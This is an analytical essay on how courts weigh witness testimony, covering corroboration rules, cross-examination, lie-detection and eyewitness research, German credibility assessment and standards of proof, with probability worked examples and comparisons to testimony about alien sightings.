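Common-law courts let ordinary witnesses give everyday judgments about matters such as identity, size, colour, time and distance. Courts made this exception because the older rule, that such witnesses could testify to facts but not opinions, never quite worked. People do not perceive bare facts, and even "it was Gray" is a conclusion from a face, a coat and a way of walking. Indiana University's *The Opinion Rule* notes that witnesses naturally say that Bob was drunk or was driving too fast, and that it would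 be "folly" to try to stop them. Some descriptions cannot be broken down further. For example, a witness may have no more basic way to say that a floor was slippery (vLex, *§ 23.03 Opinion Rule*). The rule is best understood as a preference for the most concrete testimony the witness can give.

The porter may say that Gray was drunk, and the prosecutor will then ask her what she noticed, perhaps that he swayed, dropped the keys twice and sang. She may not say that he was stealing, because that depends on what he intended and whether he had permission, and she could see neither from the window. The jurors can draw that conclusion from the same facts as well as she can, so her opinion would not help them. If he had asked her to open the gate because he "wanted to be in Mexico by Friday", she could repeat his words, and the jurors would decide what they showed.

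The same distinction applies to the testimony that scientists and doctors are accused of dismissing. One of the Minnesota brothers could tell a court that a grey disc came down in the yard, but not that it was a spacecraft from another planet, since he did not perceive where it came from. A patient could testify that she took a new pill on Monday and had a rash by Tuesday, but whether the pill caused the rash is normally a matter for an expert. Anyone who argues that courts would accept these people's word has to specify which of their claims a court would accept. A sceptic who believes that the boy saw something grey but doubts that it came from space is making roughly the same distinction as a judge would.

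### When one witness is enough

Once the court admits the porter's evidence, the Federal Rules don't require a second witness. In American and English courts, jurors are ordinarily meant to judge testimony by how convincing it is rather than by how many witnesses give it.

California tells jurors this explicitly. The instruction goes back to *People v. Rincon-Pineda* (Wright, 1975), a decision of the state's Supreme Court. A woman in Los Angeles had testified that a man staying in the bungalow behind her cottage got in at night and raped her. He denied it. At the time, California judges had to warn the jury in every sexual offence case that such a charge is "easily made and, once made, difficult to defend against", and that the law therefore required them to examine the woman's testimony with caution. The trial judge thought the warning demeaning and refused to read it. The jury convicted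 the man, and he appealed solely on the ground that the judge had left the warning out.

The warning came from Sir Matthew Hale, Lord Chief Justice in England from 1671 to 1676. Wright went back to Hale's text and found that it did not support California's use of it. Hale was arguing that courts should let children under 12 tell their stories in rape trials, even if they were too young to take an oath. He reassured readers that "it is one thing, whether a witness be admissible to be heard" and another whether the jury should believe the witness. Hale had seen malicious prosecutions and did urge caution, but in his time an accused man had no lawyer, no firm right to call witnesses and no settled presumption of innocence. California's courts adopted the caution in 1856, in a case with a 13-year-old accuser and no corroboration. By the 1940s they required the warning no matter how much corroboration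 there was.

Wright also tested the warning against conviction rates. In 1973, 36 per cent of people prosecuted for forcible rape in the United States were found guilty of that offence, compared with 45 per cent for murder and 69 per cent for larceny. The rate for rape was the lowest for any major crime on the FBI's list. These figures cannot show how many of the accusations were true, since false accusations would also lead to acquittals, but they are strong evidence against the claim that the charge was unusually hard to defend against.

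His other reason was that trials for fraud and drug dealing also tend to come down to one person's word against another's, yet jurors in those trials got no such warning about the witnesses. He concluded that people who report sexual offences deserve no more suspicion than any other complainants. The old warning was a double standard because it required jurors to scrutinise one class of witness more closely on the basis of a difference that did not exist.

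The court found that the missing warning had not harmed the defendant, so it upheld the conviction. It also abolished the warning. Wright replaced it with an instruction for every criminal case in which the law does not require corroboration. The instruction tells jurors that the testimony of one witness, if they believe it, is "sufficient for the proof of any fact", but that they should carefully review all the testimony on which the proof depends before relying on one person alone.

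Believing the witness is a demanding condition in a criminal trial, because jurors must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. The porter's testimony made it only about 69 per cent probable that Gray drove the car, so jurors who stopped at that figure would have to acquit him. To reach 95 per cent on her word alone, they would need a likelihood ratio of 171 (odds of 19 to 1, divided by prior odds of 1 to 9). If she would report a guilty Gray with probability 0.8, then the chance of her naming him when someone else took the car would have to be below half of one per cent. That is possible if she has worked with him for years, saw him under a bright lamp and said good night to him. The jury would find out whether this was so through a careful review.

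California now gives jurors a second instruction, that a conviction for sexual assault may rest on the complaining witness's testimony alone. In *People v. Gammage* (Arabian, 1992), a defendant argued that the two instructions together favoured the accuser, because the first asked jurors to review the evidence carefully and the second seemed to exempt her testimony from that review. The court disagreed, reasoning that the first tells jurors how to judge evidence from a single witness, while the second corrects the mistaken belief that the law requires corroboration. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result but wanted to drop the second instruction, because it singles out a type of crime just as Hale's warning did. His position is consistent. The majority's answer is practical and depends on whether jurors still hold the mistaken belief, but neither side had much evidence about that.

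The one-witness instruction came up again in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Ash* (2026). William Ash's daughter went to the police in 2023, aged 37, and a jury convicted him of sexually abusing and raping her when she was between 11 and 16. He testified and denied everything. On appeal he objected that the judge had told the jurors both that one witness can prove any fact and that the complaining witness's word can be enough to convict.

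However, the jurors had much more than her word. A former girlfriend of Ash's testified that she had seen him abuse the girl and had reported it to child protection services in 1998. A neighbour described seeing him grope his daughter. His former wife testified that the daughter had told her about the abuse about twenty years before the trial. She also testified that she had later seen a message from the daughter accusing him, which he answered with insults.

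They also needed more than her word, because the ordinary time limit for prosecution had run out, and California extends it in such cases only if independent evidence clearly and convincingly corroborates the allegation. Ash's lawyer argued that the one-witness instructions might have led the jury to skip the corroboration requirement. The California Court of Appeal held that the judge had kept the question of guilt separate from the time limit, which came second, and it affirmed the judgment in April 2026. The Supreme Court of California (2026) refused to review the case in July, leaving Ash's 18-year sentence in place.

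The cases that state this rule had a striking amount of other evidence. In *Rincon-Pineda* the defendant had a fresh scratch on his forehead, and a doctor described the woman's bruises to the jury. In *Gammage* the complainant had run half-dressed to a stranger's house for help. Wright cites a national study of juries from the 1960s by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, in which the prosecution did not rely on the complainant's testimony alone in any of 72 rape cases. Appeals are not a fair sample of trials, and the study is old. Still, juries may not often convict on the word of one witness even where the law allows it, and critics who compare courts with laboratories tend to overlook this distinction.

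### Where the law requires more than one witness

For a few crimes and a few kinds of witness, one person's testimony is not enough to convict. The US Constitution forbids a conviction for treason without two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court. An overt act is something the accused did, rather than something he thought or wished. If one witness saw him hand over a map on Monday and another saw him hand over a code book on Thursday, the requirement is not met, because they saw different acts. The framers knew that English governments had used treason charges against their opponents, and they accepted that some traitors would escape. Their reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's about the police commissioner, since they wanted to limit what a government could do with a compliant witness.

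California also does not allow a conviction on an accomplice's testimony without corroboration. An accomplice has firsthand knowledge of the crime, but also has an obvious motive to shift the blame and may be hoping for a lighter sentence.

Scotland applies a requirement of this sort to nearly all crimes. The prosecution needs evidence from at least two sources that the crime took place and that the accused committed it, so a Scottish jury could not convict Gray on the porter's evidence alone, however good her view. Adding the petrol receipt from his desk might be enough. When several people each accuse the same person of a similar crime that nobody else saw, their accounts can corroborate one another if the crimes are close enough in time, character and circumstances. In 2011 a judge-led review recommended abolishing the requirement, but the government dropped the plan after strong opposition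 from lawyers.

Scottish judges have since loosened the corroboration requirement themselves. In October 2023, seven judges held that a complainer's distress, if someone else saw it soon after the event, could corroborate her account of being raped. Earlier decisions had allowed distress to support only part of such an account, chiefly that she had not consented. A year later, nine judges overturned a 1938 decision and held that what a complainer told someone soon after the event could also corroborate her evidence. The Scottish Parliament changed the rules on juries and verdicts in 2025 but kept the corroboration requirement.

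The 2024 decision stretches the idea of a second source. The friend is a separate witness, but what she heard came from the complainer, and if the complainer was mistaken about who attacked her, the friend will repeat the mistake. An early report still makes it much less likely that the complainer invented the story months later, for instance during a custody dispute, and so it raises the likelihood ratio of her account. The prosecutor in *Ash* similarly offered the jury the daughter's conversation with her stepmother as an example of independent corroboration.

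### Testimony that no jury may rely on

Appeal judges hardly ever ask whether they would have believed a witness, because, unlike the jury, they did not see her testify. They make an exception for testimony that could not be true. *People v. Thornton* (Sullivan, 1974) gives California's test. An appeal court can reject testimony that the trial court believed only if the testimony is physically impossible or its falsity is apparent without inferences or deductions. Lawyers call the second kind inherently improbable. Federal courts have a similar rule for testimony about things the witness could not physically have observed, or events that the laws of nature rule out.

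If the porter swore that she recognised Gray's face from a room with no view of the yard, a conviction that rested on her word would have to be overturned. The conviction could stand if she had merely waited three days before telling anyone, or could not explain what she was doing at the window at two in the morning. Those are reasons to doubt her, but the jury has already had the chance to consider them. In *People v. Mayberry* (Richardson, 1975), the court used this reasoning to reject the defendants' argument that a rape complainant's story was inherently improbable, although it overturned the rape conviction because of a mistake in the instructions about consent.

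"Inherently improbable" therefore has a much narrower meaning in law than in conversation. No law of nature prevents a grey disc from coming down in a yard in Minnesota, so an appeal court would let the jury decide whether to believe any of the brothers' account.

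## How courts test witnesses, and how accurate witnesses are

Jurors have more to go on than a witness's word. By the time the night porter finishes testifying against Gray, she has sworn an oath, waited outside while other witnesses testified, and answered questions from a lawyer who wants the jury to disbelieve her. If courts have good reason to rely on the kind of account that scientists set aside, these safeguards should be a large part of that reason.

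Some safeguards mainly deter lies, while others mainly catch honest mistakes. In the earlier calculation, the porter had a 0.04 probability of naming Gray if someone else took the car. Suppose 0.03 of this comes from mistakes and 0.01 from lies. A safeguard that halved the lies would raise the likelihood ratio from 20 to about 23, and the probability that Gray took the car from 69 to 72 per cent. One that halved the mistakes would raise the ratio to 32 and the probability to 78 per cent. These figures are invented, but if most false testimony comes from honest mistakes, a court gains more by catching mistakes than by deterring lies.

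### The oath and the penalty for perjury

US federal courts require every witness to swear or affirm that she will tell the truth. Courts once relied on the fear of God to make the oath effective. Now a witness who lies under oath in a federal court also faces up to five years in prison.

Experiments suggest that some oaths reduce lying. *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 oaths with no oath in a game where 21,506 people in Britain and the United States could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths raised honest reporting by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved the evasion. The other eleven made no clear difference. The players had only small sums at stake, so the result may not carry over to someone testifying against a business partner.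 Nobody has run the equivalent experiment in real trials. A court could hardly excuse half its witnesses from the oath, and researchers would seldom know which witnesses had lied.

Perjury law applies only to witnesses who do not believe their own statements, so at most it makes honest witnesses more careful. It also misses some deliberate deception. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had had one for about six months, but did not mention that he had also had one himself. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true, and it left lawyers to deal with evasive witnesses by asking better questions.

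The threat of prosecution is weakest against a witness who has more to fear from the truth. In Minneapolis, a man told police he was certain he had seen Sherman Townsend running from a house after a break-in. No physical evidence connected Townsend to the crime, and the people in the house could not identify him, but a court convicted Townsend in 1998. *April 29; National Registry* (Levy, 2026) quotes the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of Americans who were convicted and later cleared, on what happened next. Townsend ran into the man in prison, and the man said he had committed the crime himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Minnesota pardoned Townsend in July 2025.

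### Cross-examination

Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Gray's lawyer can use it to ask the porter how far her window is from the yard, whether the lamp was on, and whether Gray once reported her for sleeping on duty. Her answers may expose a grudge or a poor view, and the jury can weigh her evidence accordingly.

Questioning works well when the witness does not know what evidence the questioner has. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2006), 82 Swedish police trainees each interviewed a student who either had or had not stolen a wallet in a staged theft. Some of the trainees had learned to hold back the evidence until the student had given a full account. Innocent students tended to mention facts that explained the evidence, while guilty ones avoided the subject or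 contradicted what the trainee already knew. The trained interviewers judged 85 per cent of the students correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the untrained ones.

Courtroom questioning is often less careful. A cross-examiner may ask leading questions, which suggest their own answer, and may press a witness who hesitates. Zajac and Hayne (2003), in *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened*, took children aged five and six to a police station and later questioned them about the visit in the style of cross-examination. About 85 per cent changed at least one answer, and they changed correct answers as readily as wrong ones. Young children are unusually suggestible, and adults may change their answers less often, but the finding is a serious problem for the idea that whether an account survives hostile questions shows whether it is true.

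The two experiments are fairly consistent with each other. Cross-examination tests an account when the lawyer has a fact to set against it, such as a photograph of the unlit yard. Without such a fact, the lawyer can only apply pressure, which affects timid witnesses more than dishonest ones. This is often the situation when a case depends on one person's word.

### Separate witnesses and earlier statements

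In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse a woman of meeting a lover in a garden. Daniel questions them separately and asks each which tree the couple were under. One names a mastic and the other an oak, and the accusation fails. On the same principle, US federal judges must keep witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify if either side requests it, though the parties and a few others may stay.

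Separation also prevents honest witnesses from mixing each other's accounts into their own memories. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory Conformity*, showed pairs of people films of the same event from different angles, so that each saw details the other had missed. Among those who then discussed the film, 71 per cent reported at least one detail that they had only heard about. Courts usually separate witnesses too late to prevent this, because by the time of the trial the porter and the cleaner may have been discussing the theft for a year.

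The best protection against such changes is a record of what the witness said first. In US federal trials, once a prosecution witness has testified, the defence can demand her earlier statements on the subject. Prosecutors must also disclose evidence that favours the accused, including any reward they have promised the witness. German judges must address changes in a witness's account when they write their reasons. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1998), ruled on cases that set one person's word against another's. If the only accusing witness departs from her earlier account on an essential point, the trial court must normally explain why she was not deliberately lying about it.

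This safeguard depends on people who may want the prosecution to succeed, since a lawyer cannot confront a witness with a statement that the police have not disclosed. Of the 97 exonerations the Registry had recorded for 2025, 55 involved officials who failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defence.

### How well people detect lies

Appeal courts defer to jurors on the assumption that watching a witness helps them judge her credibility. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies.

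Observers believe 61 per cent of honest speakers and 53 per cent of liars, so an honest speaker is about 1.15 times as likely as a liar to be believed (a likelihood ratio of 0.61 divided by 0.53). A juror who thought the porter equally likely to be lying or honest, and then found her convincing, should put the chance that she is honest at about 53 or 54 per cent. Police officers, detectives and judges are no better than students at telling liars from honest speakers, and people who feel sure of their judgment are no more accurate than those who don't.

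*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) used four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, to test whether people fail to catch liars because they look for the wrong signs. The first covered 66 kinds of behaviour in 153 samples. Observers relied only a little on eye contact, even though people all over the world believe that liars avoid it (Levine, 2018). They relied much more on whether the speaker seemed incompetent or unsure. Their impressions followed the real signs of lying quite closely, but those signs are very faint, so teaching jurors to watch more carefully would probably not help much. A nervous and inarticulate witness may also lose credibility she deserves.

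These experiments differ from trials. Most of the speakers had little to lose, and the observers usually saw a short clip with no other evidence to compare it with. Jurors hear days of evidence and can notice that the porter's story conflicts with the gate log. But they would notice this by comparing the story with the log, which they could also do by reading a transcript.

The experiments also typically use an artificial mix of half lies and half truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine how this even split affects measured accuracy. It starts from truth-default theory, the view that people believe others unless something makes them suspicious. If nine speakers in ten were honest, observers with Bond and DePaulo's figures would be right about 60 per cent of the time, because they recognise truths more often than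 lies. If they believed everyone, they would be right 90 per cent of the time. This supports Reid's case for trusting by default in ordinary life, but it is less useful to a court because nobody knows what proportion of contested testimony is honest.

### Eyewitness identification and confidence

An honest witness can still be wrong, especially about a stranger's face. In 1989 two men robbed a shop in Memphis, and a court convicted Eric Wright, who was 17, on a single identification by a witness of another race. Fingerprints from the scene did not match his. The Tennessee Innocence Project's *When the system gets it wrong* reports that he spent nearly 36 years in prison before his release in 2025. People are generally worse at recognising faces of another race, and poor light, stress and the sight of a weapon can also make identification harder.

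For decades, psychologists taught that a witness's confidence says little about her accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that this depends on when and how the police ask. They reviewed experiments in which the researchers knew who the culprit was, and set out five conditions for a fair line-up:

- It contains only one suspect, and the others are known to be innocent.
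- The suspect does not stand out.
- The witness knows that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer in charge does not know which person is the suspect.
- The officer records how confident the witness is as soon as she makes a choice.

Under these conditions, witnesses who picked the suspect with high confidence were right about 95 per cent of the time or more. Witnesses with low confidence were much less accurate.

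The 95 per cent applies when half the line-ups contain the culprit, as they typically do in such experiments. The likelihood ratio of a confident identification is then 19. If the police are less careful about whom they suspect, and only a third of their line-ups contain the culprit, the same ratio means that a confident identification has about a 90 per cent chance of being correct, even though the witnesses are just as good.

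Witnesses can become more confident between the identification and the trial. Wells and Bradfield (1998), in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*, had people watch a security video and then pick the gunman from a set of photographs that did not include him. Those who were then told that they had identified the suspect remembered having been more certain, and having had a better view, than those who got no such comment. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett found a similar change in trial records from DNA exonerations that involved mistaken identifications, where 57 per cent of the witnesses had not been certain at first but nearly all of them were by the trial.

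A court that hears only how confident a witness is at trial therefore misses the most useful part of her evidence. Legislatures have begun to address this. In 2025 Indiana passed its first law on eyewitness identification (Innocence Project, *The Breakthrough Policy Wins We Secured That Shaped 2025*). Police there must now tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the line-up, choose line-ups in which the suspect does not stand out, and follow rules about witnesses' confidence when they make an identification. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Convicting with Confidence?*, warn courts not to rely too heavily on even early confidence, because police often fail to meet all five conditions and some confident witnesses are wrong anyway. The warning is sensible, but it is a reason to record the conditions as well as the confidence.

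None of this would help much with the porter, who has worked with Gray for years. Putting Gray in a line-up would test whether she knows what he looks like, which nobody doubts, not whether he was the man in the yard.

### How jurors judge eyewitnesses

Jurors may not discount weak identifications, which makes witnesses' mistakes matter more. In an experiment described in *Reconstructing Memory* (1974), the American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus gave 150 students an account of a robbery in which a gunman had killed a grocer and his granddaughter. Of those given only circumstantial evidence, 18 per cent voted to convict, compared with 72 per cent of those told that a shop assistant had identified the defendant. A third group learned that the assistant had not been wearing his glasses and could not have seen the robber's face from where he stood, and 68 per cent of them still voted to convict.

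This result has not held up well, though it has become a standard example of jurors continuing to trust discredited eyewitnesses. Weinberg and Baron (1982) could not reproduce it in *The Discredible Eyewitness*, and in most later experiments mock jurors gave a discredited witness less weight than one who had not been discredited. Jurors can evidently take account of clear proof that a witness could not have seen what he describes.

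Jurors find it harder to notice a problem with testimony when nobody points it out. Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel (1981), in *Can People Detect Eyewitness-Identification Accuracy Within and Across Situations?*, staged thefts under poor, moderate and good viewing conditions, then showed mock jurors recordings of the witnesses answering questions. The viewing conditions greatly affected how accurate the witnesses were but had much less effect on whether the jurors believed them.

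| Viewing conditions | Witnesses who identified the right person | Jurors who believed the witness |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 33% | 62% |
| Moderate | 50% | 66% |
| Good | 74% | 77% |

Mock jurors trusted witnesses about as much as they should have when the witnesses had a good view, but far too much when the view was poor. This partly supports Shostak's suspicion that courts trust witnesses too much, though mock jurors do not deliberate for days, and their verdicts do not send anyone to prison.

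### What exonerations reveal

Exonerations show how often false testimony contributes to the wrongful convictions that are discovered. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 147 people cleared in 2024. Mistaken identifications contributed to 38 of the convictions (26 per cent), and perjury or false accusation to 106 (72 per cent). A conviction can be counted in both groups. For 2025, the Tennessee Innocence Project reports perjury or false accusation in 73 per cent of 97 cases. According to an extract in Levy's *April 14* (2026), 97 is the lowest total in any of the Registry's annual reports since 2013, but it will rise as the Registry learns of more cases.

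The National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data* defines a mistaken identification as one in which a witness wrongly took the exonerated person for someone she saw commit the crime, or saw in circumstances that suggested involvement, such as running from the scene. Perjury and false accusation cover other people's false statements against the person, including those by police officers, informants and supposed accomplices as well as alleged victims.

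The nearly three-to-one ratio of lies to mistakes among exonerations depends partly on the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show how often witnesses in general lie or make mistakes. Homicides accounted for 85 of the 147 exonerations in 2024, and sexual offences for only nine. Pew Charitable Trusts' *registry finds more exonerations in 2012* (2013) reports older figures in which deliberate misidentification was typical of wrongful homicide convictions, while honest misidentification was the leading cause in sexual assault and robbery cases. Lawyers also put more effort into cases with long sentences, and organisations that specialise in wrongful convictions, or special units in prosecutors' offices, took part in 63 per cent of the exonerations in 2024. Most of the 105 drug exonerations in 2022 followed the discovery that one Chicago police sergeant and his colleagues had planted drugs and guns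 on people. Such clusters reflect where people investigated more than how often witnesses are wrong.

Nobody can calculate an error rate for trials from these numbers either, because the Registry counts the people who were cleared but not everyone who was convicted on similar evidence. Suppose 70 people are cleared after convictions that rested on false accusations. If courts had convicted 1,000 people on similar evidence, the known error rate would be 7 per cent, but if they had convicted 100,000, it would be 0.07 per cent. The Registry also misses innocent people who were never cleared, and guilty people who went free because the jury disbelieved an honest witness.

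Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Their method relied on the exceptional care with which lawyers examine death sentences for as long as the prisoner remains under threat of execution. The figure covers all causes of error, and there is no good reason to apply it to less serious crimes, such as the theft of a company car.

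### The German method for assessing a statement

German courts have a more explicit way to test a doubtful account. A judge can ask a psychologist to assess it, usually when the witness is a child or reports abuse. The BGH (1999) set out rules for these assessments in its judgment of 30 July. A court in Ansbach had sentenced a man to six and a half years for abusing his adopted daughter, who was 14 when a psychologist assessed her and found her account credible. The defence pointed to flaws in the assessment and asked for a second one, but the court refused. The BGH consulted two experts, agreed that the assessment was flawed, and sent the case back for a new trial.

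The psychologist assesses whether this account comes from something the witness experienced, not whether she is an honest person in general. The psychologist starts by assuming that it does not, which the BGH calls the null hypothesis, and then lists the realistic ways an untrue account could have arisen. The witness might be lying, or another person's questions might have put ideas into her head. The psychologist looks for findings that would rule out each explanation, and accepts the account as true only when the assumption of untruth no longer fits the findings. In the Ansbach case, the first psychologist had considered lies and suggestion, but had not asked whether the girl might have filled gaps in her memory and so described more abuse than had taken place.

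To test for lying, the assessor examines the content of the account. The reasoning is that a liar wants to seem believable but has to build a story from general knowledge and keep it consistent, which is difficult. An invented story should therefore contain few irrelevant details, unexpected complications or actions that the witness describes without understanding them. A liar should also seldom correct herself or admit to forgetting something. The criteria in the judgment include logical consistency, the amount of detail, links to a particular time and place, unusual details, descriptions of thoughts and feelings, and remarks that favour the accused.

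The BGH accepted that each criterion is barely better than chance, but held that together they can be considerably stronger. If an account met ten criteria, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio would be about 6.2. This holds only if the criteria are independent of one another among both true and false accounts. If a gifted storyteller tends to meet all ten, an assessor who multiplies the ratios counts the same talent ten times. The BGH did not allow simple scoring, holding that no fixed number of criteria proves an account true and that a true account may lack them because the witness is frightened or has forgotten things.

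The assessor also compares what the witness has said at different times, looks for motives to accuse, traces how the accusation first came out, and asks whether this witness could have invented such an account. The last two checks matter a great deal because the content criteria cannot distinguish a true account from a suggested one. A child who has come to believe an adult's suggestion is not lying, so her account can be as detailed and natural as a true one.

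The judgment still governs German practice, according to *Expertise Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, an expert report for the German government's independent commissioner on child sexual abuse. Critics of the judgment have become more vocal, partly because many people who suffered abuse as children take the starting assumption as a sign that nobody believes them. Fegert, Gerke and colleagues (2025) argue that the BGH relied on false premises about the method's accuracy and confused two kinds of reasoning. The first combines many weak signs so that their errors tend to cancel out. The second tries to rule out alternative explanations one by one, and stops if any one of them survives, however many signs point to truth. Assessors who use the second cannot assume it is as reliable as the first. One of the BGH's own experts had noted that nobody had tested the principle of combining signs in forensic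 work, and had warned that people who set out to test whether a statement is a lie are more likely to judge it false.

Fegert and colleagues were answering Renate Volbert and other psychologists who defend the method. The defenders agree that assessors could drop the term "null hypothesis", but they think the starting assumption suits the presumption of innocence because it guards against accepting a false accusation. Fegert and colleagues reply that the presumption applies to the verdict, after the judge has weighed all the evidence, and does not require her to treat each witness's statement as untrue. Their reply seems right. If the assessor cannot rule out suggestion, the method has only failed to show that the account is true. A judge who misreads this as a finding that the account is false may throw away testimony that still has some weight.

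German courts do not always follow the research. Baade and Gölz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases*, examined 236 decisions on whether to believe people who said they had fled persecution. The judges used accepted criteria such as consistency and detail, but they also relied on how applicants behaved, which researchers have thoroughly discredited as a guide to credibility.

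Bohlander applies similar criteria to Amy, an imaginary ten-year-old who grows up in an Amish village without television. She runs home excited and reports seeing three small grey figures and a silver sphere. She describes what she saw without interpreting it, and adds that her dog growled. Other children independently tell similar stories. Bohlander asks what reason anyone could have to reject the children's evidence except a prior belief that such things are impossible. On the German approach, Amy's details count against a lie, but they do little to show that she interpreted an unfamiliar sight correctly. An honest child who mistook something ordinary for a silver sphere would also run home, and her dog might also growl.

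### How much of the trust rests on testing

Some of the tests that courts apply to testimony are good. The better ones check a witness's account against something other than how she comes across while giving it, such as her first statement, a fair line-up or a fact she did not know the questioner had. Most of this checking happens before the trial and depends on police and prosecutors keeping records and handing them over. There is much weaker evidence for the parts of the process that the public sees, in which a witness takes an oath and jurors watch her face.

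The rest of the court's trust in testimony comes from necessity. Bohlander notes that testimony is often the only evidence available and that nobody seriously proposes to do without it. A judge who refused to hear witnesses would have to let most thefts and assaults go unpunished. Necessity gives courts a strong reason to use testimony, but it doesn't make testimony more accurate, and it doesn't apply to a scientist who can wait for better evidence. Some of the better tests would work just as well outside court. Bohlander recommends that people who interview witnesses to alien encounters record the conversation, avoid leading questions and confront the witness with any earlier statement that differs. An investigator who did this with one of Shostak's callers would know more about the account than a jury learns from watching a confident witness on the stand.

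## How sure one must be, in court and elsewhere

Once a court has heard the night porter and tested her account, it must decide whether it is sure enough to act. How sure it needs to be depends on what it would do to Gray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of O. J. Simpson, whom a criminal jury acquitted in 1995 of murdering his former wife. Her family later sued him over the killing and won. Both juries may have judged correctly, because the second only had to find it more likely than not that he killed her.

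### The three standards

American courts mainly use three standards of proof at the end of a trial. The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, is the normal standard in civil cases and requires a claim to be more likely true than false. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard, though courts have not fixed how much stricter. It applies to a few civil decisions with grave consequences, such as keeping someone in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the strictest standard, is required for criminal convictions but falls short of certainty. The law could have used a continuous scale, as Clermont points out in *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, but it has settled on these three standards. French and German law in principle requires the judge to be convinced in civil and criminal cases alike.

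The U.S. Supreme Court explained the reason for the ordinary civil standard in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). A food distributor had not paid its sales representatives overtime, and argued that they were outside salesmen, whom the law exempts. The lower courts required the company to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. All nine justices agreed that the balance of probabilities was enough, because it lets the two parties "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". They would demand more only if a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases such as when the government wants to take away a person's citizenship.

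Sharing the risk equally is less attractive when one side has much more to lose. In 1982 the same court considered a New York law that let the state permanently end parents' rights over their children on the balance of probabilities. According to *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982), the majority reasoned that wrongly ending those rights would cause the parents to lose the child for good, while wrongly leaving them in place would keep the child in care for longer, though another family might still adopt the child later. The majority therefore required clear and convincing evidence. The dissenting justices also weighed the two mistakes, but they thought New York had struck a fair balance between the parents and the child.

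### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

A short calculation turns the costs of the two mistakes into a standard of proof. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given all the evidence. Let C be the cost of wrongly acting on it, for example by convicting an innocent person, and let A be the cost of wrongly not acting, for example by acquitting a guilty one. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × A. Acting is the better choice when

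(1 − p) × C < p × A

which is the same as

p > C / (C + A)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the ordinary civil standard. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that courts avoid defining reasonable doubt yet endorse Blackstone's exact ratio.

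Suppose only five employees have keys to the yard, so the prior odds that Gray took the car are 1 to 4, and the porter had a better view than in the earlier example. She would name Gray with probability 0.8 if he took the car, and with probability 0.016 if somebody else did. Her testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 50. The posterior odds are 50 to 4, so the probability that Gray took the car is 50/54, or about 0.93. A civil court should find against him, and so should a criminal court that accepts Blackstone's ratio. But a criminal court that considered a wrongful conviction twenty times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would need a probability of about 0.95, so it should acquit him even if it agreed completely with the other criminal court about the porter.

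The proportion of guilty people acquitted to innocent people convicted depends on the strength of the cases that prosecutors bring, so a threshold of 0.91 does not mean that courts will acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict. If 80 of 100 defendants have a probability of guilt of 0.95 and the other 20 have a probability of 0.2, the court convicts the 80, of whom about four are innocent, and acquits the 20, of whom about four are guilty. A threshold of 0.5 leads to the fewest mistakes in total, so a criminal court that demands 0.91 accepts more mistakes overall to make fewer of the worse kind, convicting innocent people.

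The formula leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, which fuller versions include. Under the formula, the threshold could also change with the charge, and legal scholars disagree about whether it should. Convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are both worse in a murder case than in a shoplifting case, so the ratio of the two harms may not change much.

### The numbers that judges and jurors give

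Judges seldom put numbers on these standards in court, but many have done so for researchers. McCauliff sent a questionnaire to all US federal judges in 1981, and more than 170 gave figures. Between 2007 and 2012, 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, answered similar questions for *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016). The 2016 article also reports answers from 69 Illinois jurors surveyed by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan around 1970.

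| Who answered | Balance of probabilities | Clear and convincing evidence | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges (McCauliff) | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Mostly state judges (*Legal Standards By The Numbers*) | 54% | 73% | 90% |
| Illinois jurors (Simon and Mahan) | 73% | no figure | 79% |

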